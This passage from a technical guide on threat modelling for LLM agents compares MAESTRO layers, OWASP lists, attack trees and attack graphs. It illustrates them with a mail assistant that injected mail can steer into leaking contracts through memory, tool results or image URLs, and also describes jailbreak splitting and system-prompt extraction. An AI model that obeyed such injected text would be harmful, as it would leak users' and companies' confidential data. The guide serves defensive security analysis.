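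The playbook concludes that no single-layer analysis would have discovered the complete chain. That is probably right, but a review of layer 2 alone could have found the decisive part. One of the playbook's questions for that layer is what data feeds the retrieval system. The full answer, "the policy documents and the agent's memory", should have worried a reviewer. The reviewer would still have needed layer 3 to learn that the system's response leads to a payment.

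A shorter account in MAESTRO's *Case Studies* gives a different second step, in which the database returns existing content that appears to support the invented rule. In the longer version, the company's remedy is to keep the model's output out of the policy database. That wouldn't help in the shorter version, where the agent would have to check that the passage it retrieved contains the rule.

The same case also includes many threats that don't require a chain. If the policy changes and the index is out of date, the agent could apply the old rules. A workflow fault could let it skip the validation step, and somebody could leave the agent's credentials in a code repository. Reviewing each layer separately is useful for finding threats like these.

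The playbook describes all three case studies as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. They illustrate cross-layer findings, but whoever writes such a case knows the chain before imagining the reviews that miss it. The cases therefore can't show how often a team starting with only the architecture would find the chain.

### Choosing which combinations to examine

MAESTRO's *Overview* warns that the attack surface of a system with several agents grows combinatorially with the number of components. Dividing the system into layers leaves fewer combinations to check, but still many. Seven layers give 21 pairs (7 × 6 / 2), 35 triples (7 × 6 × 5 / 6), and 120 combinations of two or more layers in total. An attack also moves through layers in a particular order, and counting each order separately turns the 35 triples into 210. That count still omits paths that return to a layer, such as the mail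 assistant's leak, which begins and ends in layer 7.

The playbook's main guidance for choosing among these combinations is its seven patterns. Five are triples, one is a pair, and one covers all the layers, which leaves 30 triples and 20 pairs without a pattern. Layer 3 is in all five triples, which makes sense because the agent acts there. Huang's own example, which goes from infrastructure to stored data to the model, isn't one of the five.

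The MAESTRO playbook also has a shorter procedure for single agents, which concentrates the layer-by-layer work on layers 1, 3, 4 and 6 and then turns to the patterns that apply. This saves time, but the mail assistant also needs close analysis of layer 2, which holds three of its six components (mail ingestion, the document store and memory). The stranger's text passes through that layer on its way to the planner.

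Analysts could instead start with the combinations of layers that the system's own flows connect. If the host is placed in layer 4, the mail assistant's ten flows and the planner's calls to the model directly connect only five pairs of layers: 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 2 and 7, 3 and 4, and 3 and 7. Pairs that share a layer combine into six triples. Patterns 1 and 3 cover two of them, and the team would have to examine the other four without a pattern, which would take an afternoon rather than a month.

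This filter also misses attacks through the host. Every component runs on the host, so an attacker who controls it can alter the document store without using any of the ten flows. Huang's example begins in much the same way. A team should therefore count "runs on" as a connection, along with the flows.

### Threats missing from the OWASP guide

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the OWASP guide with research on how groups of agents fail. They propose 17 further classes of threat, and judge that the guide doesn't cover ten of them and only partly covers the other seven.

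One of the ten is the heterogeneous multi-agent exploit, in which an attacker splits a forbidden task among agents that each stay within their own rules. In the example given, a leading model with strict refusal policies writes code while a jailbroken model, whose safety rules someone has defeated, supplies unsafe wording. Together they produce a vulnerable result that neither model alone detects. The class belongs in any list of threats between components, but the example is imperfect because a jailbroken model does not work as designed.

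In another of the ten classes, a security filter that cleans up messages between agents can remove context that the next agent needs. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a firewall that simplifies a query and drops a qualification, after which the database returns wrong or sensitive data. If the mail assistant had such a filter, a user might ask it to send a customer the catalogue "without the dealer prices", and the filter might cut the last four words. The customer would then receive the dealer prices, even though the filter and the tool runner were both working. Teams often add filters after completing a threat model, so the analysis is worth repeating once the defences are in place.

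Some of their verdicts are debatable. They count the spread of hallucinations as only partly covered because, they say, the guide treats hallucinations as isolated events. But in the expense case, a hallucination spreads from the model to the database and then to a payment, and OWASP's main threat list describes false information passing between agents. Their point is stronger when one agent accepts another's hallucination because it has trusted that agent before.

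Their extension adds classes to the taxonomy but does not change how analysts search across layers. They do recommend tests that could reveal unlisted threats, such as delaying or corrupting messages between agents to see what fails.

### Two later classifications

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026), Chu objects to sorting threats by type of attack. For example, tiny numerical changes to a model's input and a poisoned document in an agent's memory both count as "adversarial inputs", but a designer would stop the first at the model and the second at the memory. The designer therefore can't work out from a list of attack types where to put the defence.

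Chu uses seven layers, which differ from Huang's: foundation, cognition, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, ecosystem, and governance. A second dimension sorts attacks into four classes by how long they take. The first three cover attacks within one call to the model, within a session, and across several sessions. The fourth covers attacks built into the model's weights or training data, and harmful behaviour with no identifiable moment of attack. This dimension suits the mail assistant's memory well, since a false note can be stored for a week before it does any damage.

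*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) describes each threat in four ways: the parts of the system it affects, the boundaries it enters or spreads through, the security properties it violates, and the kinds of agent architecture on which researchers have tested it. Baek and colleagues argue that using only one of these descriptions hides the path of an attack, which may enter at one boundary, compromise something else and cause harm in a third place.

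| | Chu | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Layer (seven) and duration (four) | Affected surface, boundary, security property, tested architecture |
| Papers | 116 | 66, with a closer study of 22 that tested attacks and released materials; also 11 benchmarks |
| Labels | 144 placements, so most papers have one | Several allowed in each dimension |
| Less studied | Slow attacks in the top three layers | Persistent, human-agent, complex multi-agent, systemic and long-running threats |

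The six cells where Chu's top three layers meet the two slowest classes make up 21% of the 28-cell grid but hold only nine of the 144 placements, or 6.3%. Chu sorted the papers alone and put doubtful cases in the lower layer and the faster class, which moves papers out of these six cells. Chu also admitted 26 recent papers because they addressed neglected areas, which has the opposite effect. In a sensitivity analysis, the share stayed below 9%. The shortage is probably real in academic papers, but Chu's search left out most conference talks and company advisories. Chu also says that the neglected cells contain the most severe threats, but a count of papers can't establish that.

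Baek and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the gaps they found describe the studies they selected, not the whole field. Still, both surveys found little work on slow attacks and on systems of several agents. A short list of known attacks on such systems doesn't show that they are safe, because few people have looked for more.

Chu also presents a theorem that a control in one layer can't detect an attack localised in another. The theorem has limited application to the mail assistant because the leak passes through several layers. A check on outgoing messages in the tool runner can stop the leak even though the injection happened earlier, in the planner.

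The scheme of Baek and colleagues comes closer to describing a path, but they say it doesn't record order or cause. For example, in one attack on the mail assistant, a stranger's mail plants a note in memory, and a week later the note makes the planner send out a contract. In a second attack, the mail makes the planner send the contract at once and then store a false note that the user approved it. Both attacks affect the planner, memory and tools, cross the same boundaries and violate the same properties. Checking notes when the planner retrieves them could stop the first attack but wouldn't prevent the leak in the second.

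### Layers sort technology

Layers group components that use similar technology, so a map of the layers can miss the paths of data and authority that an attack follows. For example, the open and closed versions of the mail assistant differ only in which of the two planners can reach the tool runner. Both planners belong in layers 1 and 3, so the two versions look the same on the map. An analyst who follows the playbook's instruction to trace data flows would find the difference, but could trace the same flows on a diagram without layers.

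Sources can also disagree about which layer a threat belongs in. Huang lists tool misuse in layer 7, while the playbook puts it in layer 3. The playbook lists privilege compromise in both layers 4 and 6. Prompt injection is even harder to place. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) treats it as crossing layers, because a browsing agent takes in untrusted text at nearly every step. The MAESTRO playbook's comparison with other frameworks assigns direct injection to layer 1 and indirect injection to layer 3, but its procedure for single agents puts both in layer 1. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, needed its own rule for threats that alter tool descriptions, which places them in layer 7, 3 or 2 depending on what the attacker changed.

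As with the STRIDE categories, such overlap does little harm when one team analyses the whole system. It is riskier when a company gives each layer to a different team, because the model team and the framework team may each leave indirect injection to the other. The overlap also makes counts by layer hard to compare between studies.

The threat numbering adds to the confusion. The playbook takes T1 to T15 from OWASP's list and adds its own threats, numbered up to T47. Its T16 is a model that gives inconsistent answers, and its T17 is an index whose contents drift from the current documents. In OWASP's December 2025 version, T16 is the abuse of protocols between agents and T17 is a compromised supply chain. The playbook came out two months later but was based on the earlier version, which stopped at T15. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* warns that the higher numbers are the playbook's own and may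 differ from OWASP's.

The codes for the Top 10 are worse, because the playbook presents them as OWASP's. Only ASI07, on communication between agents, clearly covers the same subject in the playbook and in OWASP's published list. A team that records only "T16" or "ASI05" in its threat model should add the threat's name and the document it came from.

### Layers as a check for omissions

Some practitioners who use MAESTRO give the layers a smaller role. Schneider finds threats by other means and uses the layers to check that the analysis has covered the whole architecture. When Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into their scanner, they found that the layers worked better as context than as labels. For each finding, the scanner checks where the behaviour starts, what feeds into it and what actions follow. This answers much of the objection that layers sort only technology, though mainly because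 of the analysis of inputs and actions.

The check for omissions finds two problems in the mail assistant. Layer 5 is empty, because the design has no log, no monitoring and nobody who reviews what the assistant sends. Layer 6 contains credentials but nothing that decides when the assistant may use them. Tracing the ten flows wouldn't reveal either problem, since no flow leads to a component that doesn't exist. With layer 5 empty, the company couldn't find out after a leak which mail had caused it, though an empty layer isn't always a mistake in other designs.

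## Tracing attack paths and building attack trees

A map of layers can show that the mail assistant has no log, but to find the contract leak, the team has to trace a stranger's text from the component where it enters to the component where it can do harm. This route is called an attack path. The team then lists, rates and tries to block attack paths instead of single threats.

The change matters because threats and paths don't match one to one. The contract leak involves at least three entries in OWASP's Top 10: goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse. A team that traces the path can treat these as one attack with three places to stop it, rather than as three separate problems. Conversely, prompt injection is a single entry on the list that can start many paths. *SoK* observes that real incidents rarely depend on a single flaw, because attackers combine weaknesses from several stages.

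### Five routes from sender to recipient

Anyone with the table of ten flows can trace the mail assistant's routes by hand. The routes branch only at the planner and the tool runner. The planner can pass text to the tool runner (F5) or to memory (F7), and the tool runner can send text out (F10) or return a result to the planner (F6).

There is one direct route from the outside sender to the outside recipient. If the planner may also pass text through memory and tool results, at most once each, there are five routes in all.

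| Route | Flows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | F1, F2, F3, F5, F10 | A mail gets the planner to send out a contract |
| Through memory | F1, F2, F3, F7, F8, F5, F10 | The mail plants a note, and a later session sends the contract |
| Through a tool result | F1, F2, F3, F5, F6, F5, F10 | The planner looks up the address of a customer who is really the attacker, then sends the contract there |
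| Memory, then a tool result | F1, F2, F3, F7, F8, F5, F6, F5, F10 | A planted note makes a later session do the same lookup and send the contract |
| A tool result, then memory | F1, F2, F3, F5, F6, F7, F8, F5, F10 | The planner looks up the address and stores it as the supplier's, and a later session sends the contract there |

The list already helps with choosing defences. A filter on notes affects three of the five routes, and so does a filter on tool results. A check on outgoing mail at F10 affects all five.

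A route shows where the stranger's text goes, but a complete attack also needs other conditions to hold at the same time. The planner does nothing until a user makes a request (F4), and the tool runner can't send mail without credentials (F9), yet F4 and F9 appear on none of the five routes. The contract also has to reach the planner from the document store.

### Why the list needs a limit

*LLM agents security duality* (2026) defines attack path modelling as systematically representing every feasible progression of an attack from a first compromise to a final objective. Nobody can list every such path for the mail assistant, because text can go round either loop any number of times.

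| Most passes allowed through each loop | Routes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 69 |
| 10 | 705,431 |
| No limit | Infinitely many |

An attack path may continue past the point where the agent's own cap on repeated steps should stop it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that an outsider's input can make an agent repeat itself, and that such caps may be missing, switched off or applied to only part of a loop.

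Tracing each loop once is nearly enough for placing controls, since longer routes reuse the same flows. But the five routes leave out one pair of consecutive flows, F8 followed by F7, in which the planner reads a note and then writes a new one. Suppose the company deletes every note after thirty days. If a planted note contained an instruction to copy it, its text would survive in the copies, and a team that traced each loop only once could wrongly believe that planted text never lasts longer than a month. It would be safer to keep tracing routes until every possible pair of consecutive flows has appeared at least once. The list would still be finite, though it could miss attacks that need a longer sequence.

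Software can also trace attack paths. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's source code into a graph of components and the calls and data flows between them. The system marks weaknesses and built-in defences on the graph, then looks for paths from outside input through a weakness to a dangerous operation. For each path, it writes an attack and runs it against the real agent. Across five popular open-source coding agents, it found an average of 14 paths and confirmed an average of 8.8 vulnerabilities per agent. In another program, Langflow, it found 11 vulnerabilities, while a tool that only scans code found none that anyone could trigger.

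These short, accurate lists may omit leaks in which every component works as designed, because AgentLens looks for paths through weaknesses it has recognised.

### Schneider's five zones

Schneider offers a workshop method in which a team sorts the system into five zones, according to the part each component plays in an attack. The zones are meant to supplement OWASP's existing list of threats by showing the team where to look for those threats and where an attack can go next.

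| Zone | What it covers | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Every channel that brings text to the agent, including tool descriptions and retrieved documents | Incoming mail (F1), retrieved files (F3), requests (F4), tool results (F6) |
| 2. Planning | Interpreting the goal and choosing tools | Planner |
| 3. Tools | Carrying out actions | Tool runner, with its credentials (F9) and outgoing mail (F10) |
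| 4. Memory | Whatever the agent keeps between steps or sessions | Memory (F7, F8) |
| 5. Communication between agents | Messages among cooperating agents | Empty, because there is only one agent |

The direct route goes through zones 1, 2 and 3, and the route through memory goes through zones 1, 2, 4, 2 and 3. The zones group a stranger's mail with a tool's description because both bring in text that somebody else wrote, whereas MAESTRO's layers separate them. Neither the zones nor the layers show the difference between the open and closed versions of the assistant unless somebody also draws the connections.

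Schneider's slides for a 2026 talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, add questions for each crossing between zones. For the crossing from planning to tools, one question is whether access to tools and credentials depends on the current task. For the crossing from tools to memory, one is whether unchecked tool output can enter lasting memory. The slides tell the team to count any question it can't answer "yes" as a gap, which is a slip, because "yes" is the bad answer to the memory question. The questions are good, but the team should write out its answers in words.

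### The eight steps

The method has three phases: finding attack paths (discovery), turning the worst of them into attack trees and choosing controls (formalisation), and trying to defeat those controls (validation).

| Phase | Step | Example from the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1. Place the components in zones and mark flows and boundaries | Memory goes in zone 4 |
| | 2. List every channel an attacker could use in each zone | Mail, notes and tool results |
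| | 3. Walk a concrete attack through the zones | A supplier's mail asks for a rival's contract |
| Formalisation | 4. Build attack trees for the riskiest attacks | The goal is to get the contract out |
| | 5. Label each step with its OWASP Top 10 risk | Steering the planner is ASI01 |
| | 6. Use the AIUC-1 crosswalk to look for controls | B006 asks which services the agent may reach |
| Validation | 7. Ask how each control could fail | What if an approved recipient forwards its mail automatically? |
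| | 8. Apply the three-property test for data theft to each type of session, then use MAESTRO to check for omissions | Layer 5 is empty |

The team finds most of the threats in step 3. At each point on the path, it asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what would happen if that control failed. Schneider advises against proposing fixes before the team understands the whole path. Controls must be in place by the end of step 6, because otherwise there would be nothing to attack in step 7. Schneider also wants at least two independent controls for every high-priority step, since a single one may fail.

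### A request that passes through three agents

In Schneider's customer service system, hidden instructions in a customer's request lead to an unauthorised account change. This attack shows what step 3 adds. The table shows the request's path from agent to agent.

| What happens | Zone | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage agent reads the request | Input to planning | Can a customer's text steer this agent? | Yes |
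| The triage agent passes the request to the knowledge agent | Between agents | Does anything remove instructions from the message? | No |
| The knowledge agent passes its findings to the transaction agent | Between agents | Does the transaction agent treat the message as untrusted? | No |
| The transaction agent changes the account | Tools | Does a person have to approve the change? | No |
| The supervisor logs the change as legitimate | Memory | Does anyone compare it with the original request? | No |

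Blocking messages from the triage agent to the transaction agent would not stop the attack on this path, because the instructions travel through the knowledge agent. The slides describe the general problem as two services that exchange instructions through a third without ever calling each other directly. Schneider's separation between the exposed agent and the powerful one therefore has to cover indirect routes, which a team can only check by following them.

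In step 7, Schneider asks what happens if the people who approve sensitive changes grow tired and approve everything, and proposes increasing scrutiny automatically when the approval rate passes 95%. That would catch some careless approvers, but it could also penalise a team whose requests are nearly all legitimate. Schneider also asks what happens if the malicious text stays in the supervisor's memory and affects other customers, and proposes starting each customer's session with a clean context.

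### Attack trees

A written scenario describes one way an attack can happen, while an attack tree also shows the alternatives. Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) made the idea well known. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it break the goal into steps. The attacker must complete every step under an AND node, but only one under an OR node.

Schneier's example is a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have installed it badly. These are alternatives, so they form an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker has to get the owner to say it and also overhear it, so those two steps form an AND node. Analysts can assign values to the lowest steps and use them to calculate the values of the nodes above. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its steps and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest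 option.

An attack tree can be used to test a defence on paper. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the safe's combination. If the owner raises that person's pay and the bribe needed rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs only $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them. A list of threats would show only that bribery had become four times as expensive.

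The type of node matters as much as the numbers. The slides include a tree for the customer service attack that puts "messages passed verbatim, unsanitized" and the routing from triage to transaction under an OR node. The attacker seems to need both, because the route only helps if the instructions survive it. Read literally, the tree implies that the attack would still work if a team sanitised the messages. The same tree also requires the supervisor to fail before the account can be changed. That is right if the supervisor has to approve changes beforehand, but wrong if it only logs them, because the money will be gone before anyone reads the log.

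### The arithmetic of a malicious tool server

Schneider also gives a simple tree for a malicious MCP server that steals a developer's credentials. The structure below is Schneider's, but the probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic.

- **Goal: the attacker obtains the developer's credentials (AND)**
  - A developer installs the malicious server: 0.1
  - Malicious instructions reach the agent (OR)
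    - The tool's description contains them: 0.5
    - Somebody changes the tool after its approval: 0.2
  - The server can reach stored credentials: 0.5
  - The agent can connect to the attacker's address: 0.5

If the steps are independent, the probability of an AND node is the product of its steps' probabilities. The probability of an OR node is 1 minus the chance that every option fails. The instructions therefore arrive with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, and the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.015.

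If the company restricts outgoing connections and this cuts the last figure from 0.5 to 0.05, the total falls to 0.0015, a tenth of what it was. If it instead used a perfect scanner for tool descriptions, the total would fall only to 0.005, because the scanner would remove the likelier of the two ways in but leave the other.

The steps may not be independent, as this calculation assumes. A developer who installs unknown servers without checking them may well also leave passwords in the project folder and have no limits on outgoing connections. If that were true of everyone who installed the server, the attack would succeed with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, four times the first answer, even though the company-wide figure for each step would be unchanged. Depending on how the steps are correlated, the same five figures are compatible with any overall probability from 0 to 0.1. Attackers make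 the independence assumption even less reliable by choosing the targets with the weakest defences.

### When one exit closes and others stay open

The drop to 0.0015 also assumes that one restriction blocks every exit. Schneider's slides list four exits for this attack: a direct connection to the attacker, a coded web address on an approved site, the inputs of a logged tool call, and an image that the user's program loads automatically. The last two work without an obvious connection to the attacker.

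Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MATRA*, with a system much like the mail assistant. They modelled a developer who runs a small booking service and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' mail. The agent can run commands, query the customer database and send messages. In one tree, a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' data by mail, which requires the attacker to steer the model AND get the data out.

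The researchers rate each way of doing this as low, moderate or high in likelihood. They take the highest rating under each of the two requirements, then combine the lower of those two ratings with the impact to get a score of up to 9. The attack scores 9 at first, and it still scores 9 after the developer puts the command tool in a sandbox with no network access, because the mail tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also put data in the URL of an image, which the developer's chat program then fetches without a click.

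The score falls to 3 only with two further controls, a list of permitted mail recipients and a filter for web addresses in the agent's replies. The likelihood that an attacker can steer the model stays high throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' mail. These ratings are expert judgements that nobody tested by attacking the system. But the main finding, that the sandbox leaves two exits open, depends on where the tools run and not on the ratings.

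### The healthcare study

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies attack trees to a larger design, in which patients or staff type questions into a web application. An orchestrator plans the work, stores intermediate data, and calls a language model and outside services such as translators. A separate platform holds the health records.

The researchers had already applied STRIDE to the components, using eight trust boundaries: the user, the healthcare platform, external resources, the orchestrator, interaction with the model, external communication, model management and data logging. They found the resulting threats too vague to rate, because it is hard to tell from a threat to one component what would eventually happen to a patient. They therefore started again from three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking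 health records and making the system unavailable.

The paper includes the tree and scores only for the first goal. The tree's five main branches are prompt injection, poorly managed sessions, errors in the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. The paper derives four risks from these branches and scores the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
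|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised medical procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood is meant to come from the easiest path. For a wrong diagnosis, that is direct prompt injection, which needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. This is a sensible way to rank urgent problems, but it understates how much work remains. If the hospital blocked prompt injection completely, intercepting web traffic would still have a likelihood of 3 in the study's table, and the score would fall only from 20 to 15. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that the next easiest path would then determine the likelihood. The scores are their own estimates for now, and they plan to have doctors and security specialists check the ratings.

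### Attacks that disappear inside a boundary

As in their earlier study, Nagaraja and Bahsi treat flows that cross a boundary as possible attack paths and assume that flows within a boundary are secure because the parts inside it trust each other. In a cross-boundary threat, an attacker exploits that trust.

In the hospital design, one boundary surrounds the whole orchestrator, including its planner and its store of intermediate data. If an attacker tampers with a translation, the text crosses a boundary when it reaches the orchestrator, so the analysis covers that step. But if the orchestrator then stores the text and the planner reuses it in a later prompt, both steps happen inside the boundary, where analysts assume there are no threats.

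The tree restores some of these attacks by including poisoned memory and injected tasks in its orchestrator branch. But according to the study, such attacks often require access to the orchestrator's own environment or a foothold in the network, and the branch has a likelihood of only 2 to 3. Someone who supplies a bad translation needs neither, and the orchestrator itself carries out the rest of the attack. The assumption therefore removes some attacks from the list of flows and may make others look harder than they are.

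If the team drew a single boundary around the mail assistant's six components, all five routes would look the same, entering at F1 and leaving at F10. The team would miss the delayed attacks through memory and the attacks that depend on a tool's result, so it would have no reason to add a control for either.

### What the analysts don't imagine

The most serious objection to these methods is that a team can only trace the attacks it thinks of. Schneier conceded in 1999 that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. He recommended giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Schneider's examples don't answer the objection, because researchers had already described attacks of each kind.

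To widen the search, Schneider has the team treat every agent as a possible adversary, first as one that has gone wrong by itself and then as one that an outsider has hijacked. The team then writes an "evil user story" for each, in the format software teams use for ordinary features. For the mail assistant, one might read: "As a supplier, I want the assistant to send me my rival's contract, so that I can undercut its price." The person suggests where the attack path starts, the wish becomes the top of the tree, and the result helps the team rate the harm.

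This takes little effort and produces goals more specific than "the attacker compromises the agent", but it still relies on imagination. It also suits deliberate attacks better than accidents like the invented expense rule. Van hamme and colleagues handle accidents with separate trees. In one, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too.

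### How large the trees grow

Trees also grow quickly because they can't contain loops or merge branches. Each of the mail assistant's five routes needs its own branch, with the shared steps repeated. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate trees from the source code of seven sample applications. The system produced 12 threats per application and about 240 attack steps, at an average cost of $7.78 and nine minutes of running time. A panel of language models rated the trees 0.64 out of 1, between "acceptable" and "good".

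At that price, the main constraint is the time it takes someone to read the 240 steps. A single request to the same model produced 87 steps for $1.33, and its trees scored 0.59. ThreatForest also builds each threat's tree separately, so a stolen role that allows both data theft and higher privileges appears twice, and the trees can't draw on one another during construction. This is a weakness for threats that arise from connections between components, although a later stage identifies attack techniques that several trees share.

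Schneier proposed managing the growth of attack trees by reusing them. Once somebody has built a tree for an e-mail program, other teams can attach it to their own trees and need only the value at its top. Reuse works less well for agents, because the danger of a mail tool depends on which planner can call it.

### Guessed probabilities

Nobody has good figures for how often developers install malicious servers. The slides suggest giving each control a bypass rate, but they cite no source for their examples, such as a classifier that stops about 85% of injections. Writing such guesses to two decimal places can make them look like measurements.

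Comparisons are more reliable than totals. In the tool server tree, cutting the last step's probability to a tenth cuts the total to a tenth whatever the other figures are, as long as the steps are independent. Van hamme and colleagues avoid false precision by using only three grades and recording the rating of every step so that others can dispute it. Their rule of taking the highest rating ignores the number of options, a flaw they partly acknowledge. Five independent exits with a 0.3 chance each give the attacker about a 0.83 chance that at least one works, but the rule would rate them the same as a single exit.

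### Graphs generated from a threat library

An attack graph avoids the repetition in trees by drawing each step once and letting paths share it. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) generates such graphs automatically, which also makes them depend less on what one team can think of. The tool takes a description of the agents and their connections, together with a library of 44 known attacks on particular language models. It then applies logical rules to work out what an attacker could reach. One rule marks an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if the agent takes input from users, the library lists a suitable attack on its model, and nothing cleans the input.

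They tested the tool on a trip planner and on a group of agents that fetch, sort and answer e-mail. In the e-mail case, the attacker first sends a message that makes the system reveal its instructions. The attacker then requests a list of recent confidential e-mails in a second message disguised as an urgent task, and the system replies with their senders, subjects and opening words. The tool's graph contained every step of both demonstrated attacks.

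That success shows less than it seems to, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for these attack scenarios themselves. Their rule for data leakage also unnecessarily requires that the agent can be made to leak its instructions, as it did after the first message. An attacker who guessed how the system worked could send only the second message. If the company fixed only the leak of instructions, the graph would show no path to the confidential mail, even though the second message might still work.

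The method for listing paths extends each path until no further step is possible. As published, it doesn't check whether a step has already occurred, so it would never finish on a graph with a loop like the mail assistant's.

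## Finding dangerous combinations of individually safe tools

ATAG's graphs can only connect attacks that are already in its library. A team can instead start from the tools and look for dangerous combinations, whether or not anybody has described an attack that uses them. This is manageable for the mail assistant, which has only a few tools, but harder for the many agents that have dozens.

### Compositional threats

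A compositional threat is a cross-boundary threat in which the system permits every tool call, but the sequence of calls does something nobody meant to permit. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a compositional attack as one that spreads a harmful effect over operations that can each be legitimate, where the order, inputs and authorisation of those operations determine whether the combination crosses a protected boundary.

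In their first example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to read a value from a local file and put it in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's access key, and putting it in the record leaks it to an outsider who controls the domain.

A compositional threat can also cause harm when no data leaves the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) describes a database tool that handles confidential records and a planning tool cleared only for less sensitive internal data. Each tool works correctly, but if an agent passes the records to the planning tool, that tool processes them without the access controls the company requires for confidential data.

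Reviewing each tool separately before installation can miss dangerous combinations. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that audits configuration files and another that sends messages to web addresses. Code scanners and language-model reviewers correctly certify each tool as harmless on its own. But both tools can use the same scratch file, so the second can send out secrets that the first saves there.

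### Counting the sequences

Checking every sequence of tool calls soon becomes impractical. If tools can be repeated, ten tools give 10 single calls, 10² = 100 sequences of two calls and 10³ = 1,000 sequences of three, for a total of 1,110. Fifty tools give 127,550 sequences of one to three calls.

Tracing data from untrusted sources to privileged actions reduces the number of combinations to check. Suppose two of the ten tools bring in outside text and two others can take privileged actions, such as sending mail or deleting records. An outsider's attack then has to start with one of the first two and end with one of the other two. Suppose also that only three of the ten tools could pass the attacker's text along as the middle step.

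| Sequences that remain | One call | Two calls | Three calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| From outside text to a privileged action | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 | 44 |
| The same, with a middle tool that can pass the text along | 0 | 4 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 16 |

One person could review 16 sequences in a morning. But the last row is less reliable than the one above it, because the planner can copy text from any earlier result into any later call. The filter also misses harms that don't start with outside text, such as the planning tool's mistake.

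The order of tool calls matters when judging a single run. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), a database reader and a tool that updates GitHub projects both pass review, and the system blocks the update only if the agent has already read sensitive records. When listing threats, though, a team can usually ignore order, because an agent that has both tools can generally call them in either order. If order is ignored, ten tools form only 175 sets of one, two or three.

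### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison warns that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A team can use this rule to find threats without having to imagine the attacker's message. For each kind of session, the team notes what supplies each condition and lists data theft as a threat wherever all three are present.

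In the mail assistant, company files (F3) and notes (F8) supply the private data, strangers' mail (F1, F2, F3) supplies the untrusted content, and the mail tool (F10) can send data out. An ordinary session about the shipment to Lyon therefore meets all three conditions, and the analyst adds the contract leak to the threat list within minutes. The rule also distinguishes the open version of the assistant from the closed one, which a flat checklist could not do.

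| Planner | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Data theft on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open version, inbox planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Open version, files planner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Closed version, inbox planner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Closed version, files planner | Yes | No | Yes | No |

This works only because the table has a row for each planner. Taken as a whole, both versions meet all three conditions.

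A team that checks each session separately can miss the delayed attack that reaches the closed version through shared memory. Unless the team counts the stranger's note as untrusted, neither the session that writes it nor the one that reads it seems to meet all three conditions. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes such a rule for coding agents that share files. When an agent that has read sensitive or outside data writes a file, the system tracks the file's origin. If a second agent reads that file and then tries to use the network, the system blocks the attempt unless somebody has authorised the file's release.

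The way out is the hardest condition to judge. Willison counts even a link that the agent offers to the user. Claude Cowork by default allowed outgoing web traffic only to approved addresses, but one of these belonged to Anthropic's own service. In an attack Willison described in January 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could have the agent upload files to the attacker's account there. Willison still considers the way out the easiest condition to remove without making an agent far less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing requests, though it does not stop prompt injection itself.

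Better models may make the rule less urgent. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of the automatic permission checks in Claude Code, its coding agent. An outside firm made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Willison still doubts that the checks could stop a malicious software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions fetch a second one. If the attempts were independent, no successes in 720 would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. A team could reasonably rate the threat as less likely after this test, but should still list it.

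### Harms the trifecta does not catch

Suppose the company replaces the mail assistant's mail tool with one for deleting customer records. A stranger's mail could still get the assistant to delete the records. Nothing would leave the company, so the trifecta rule wouldn't list this combination.

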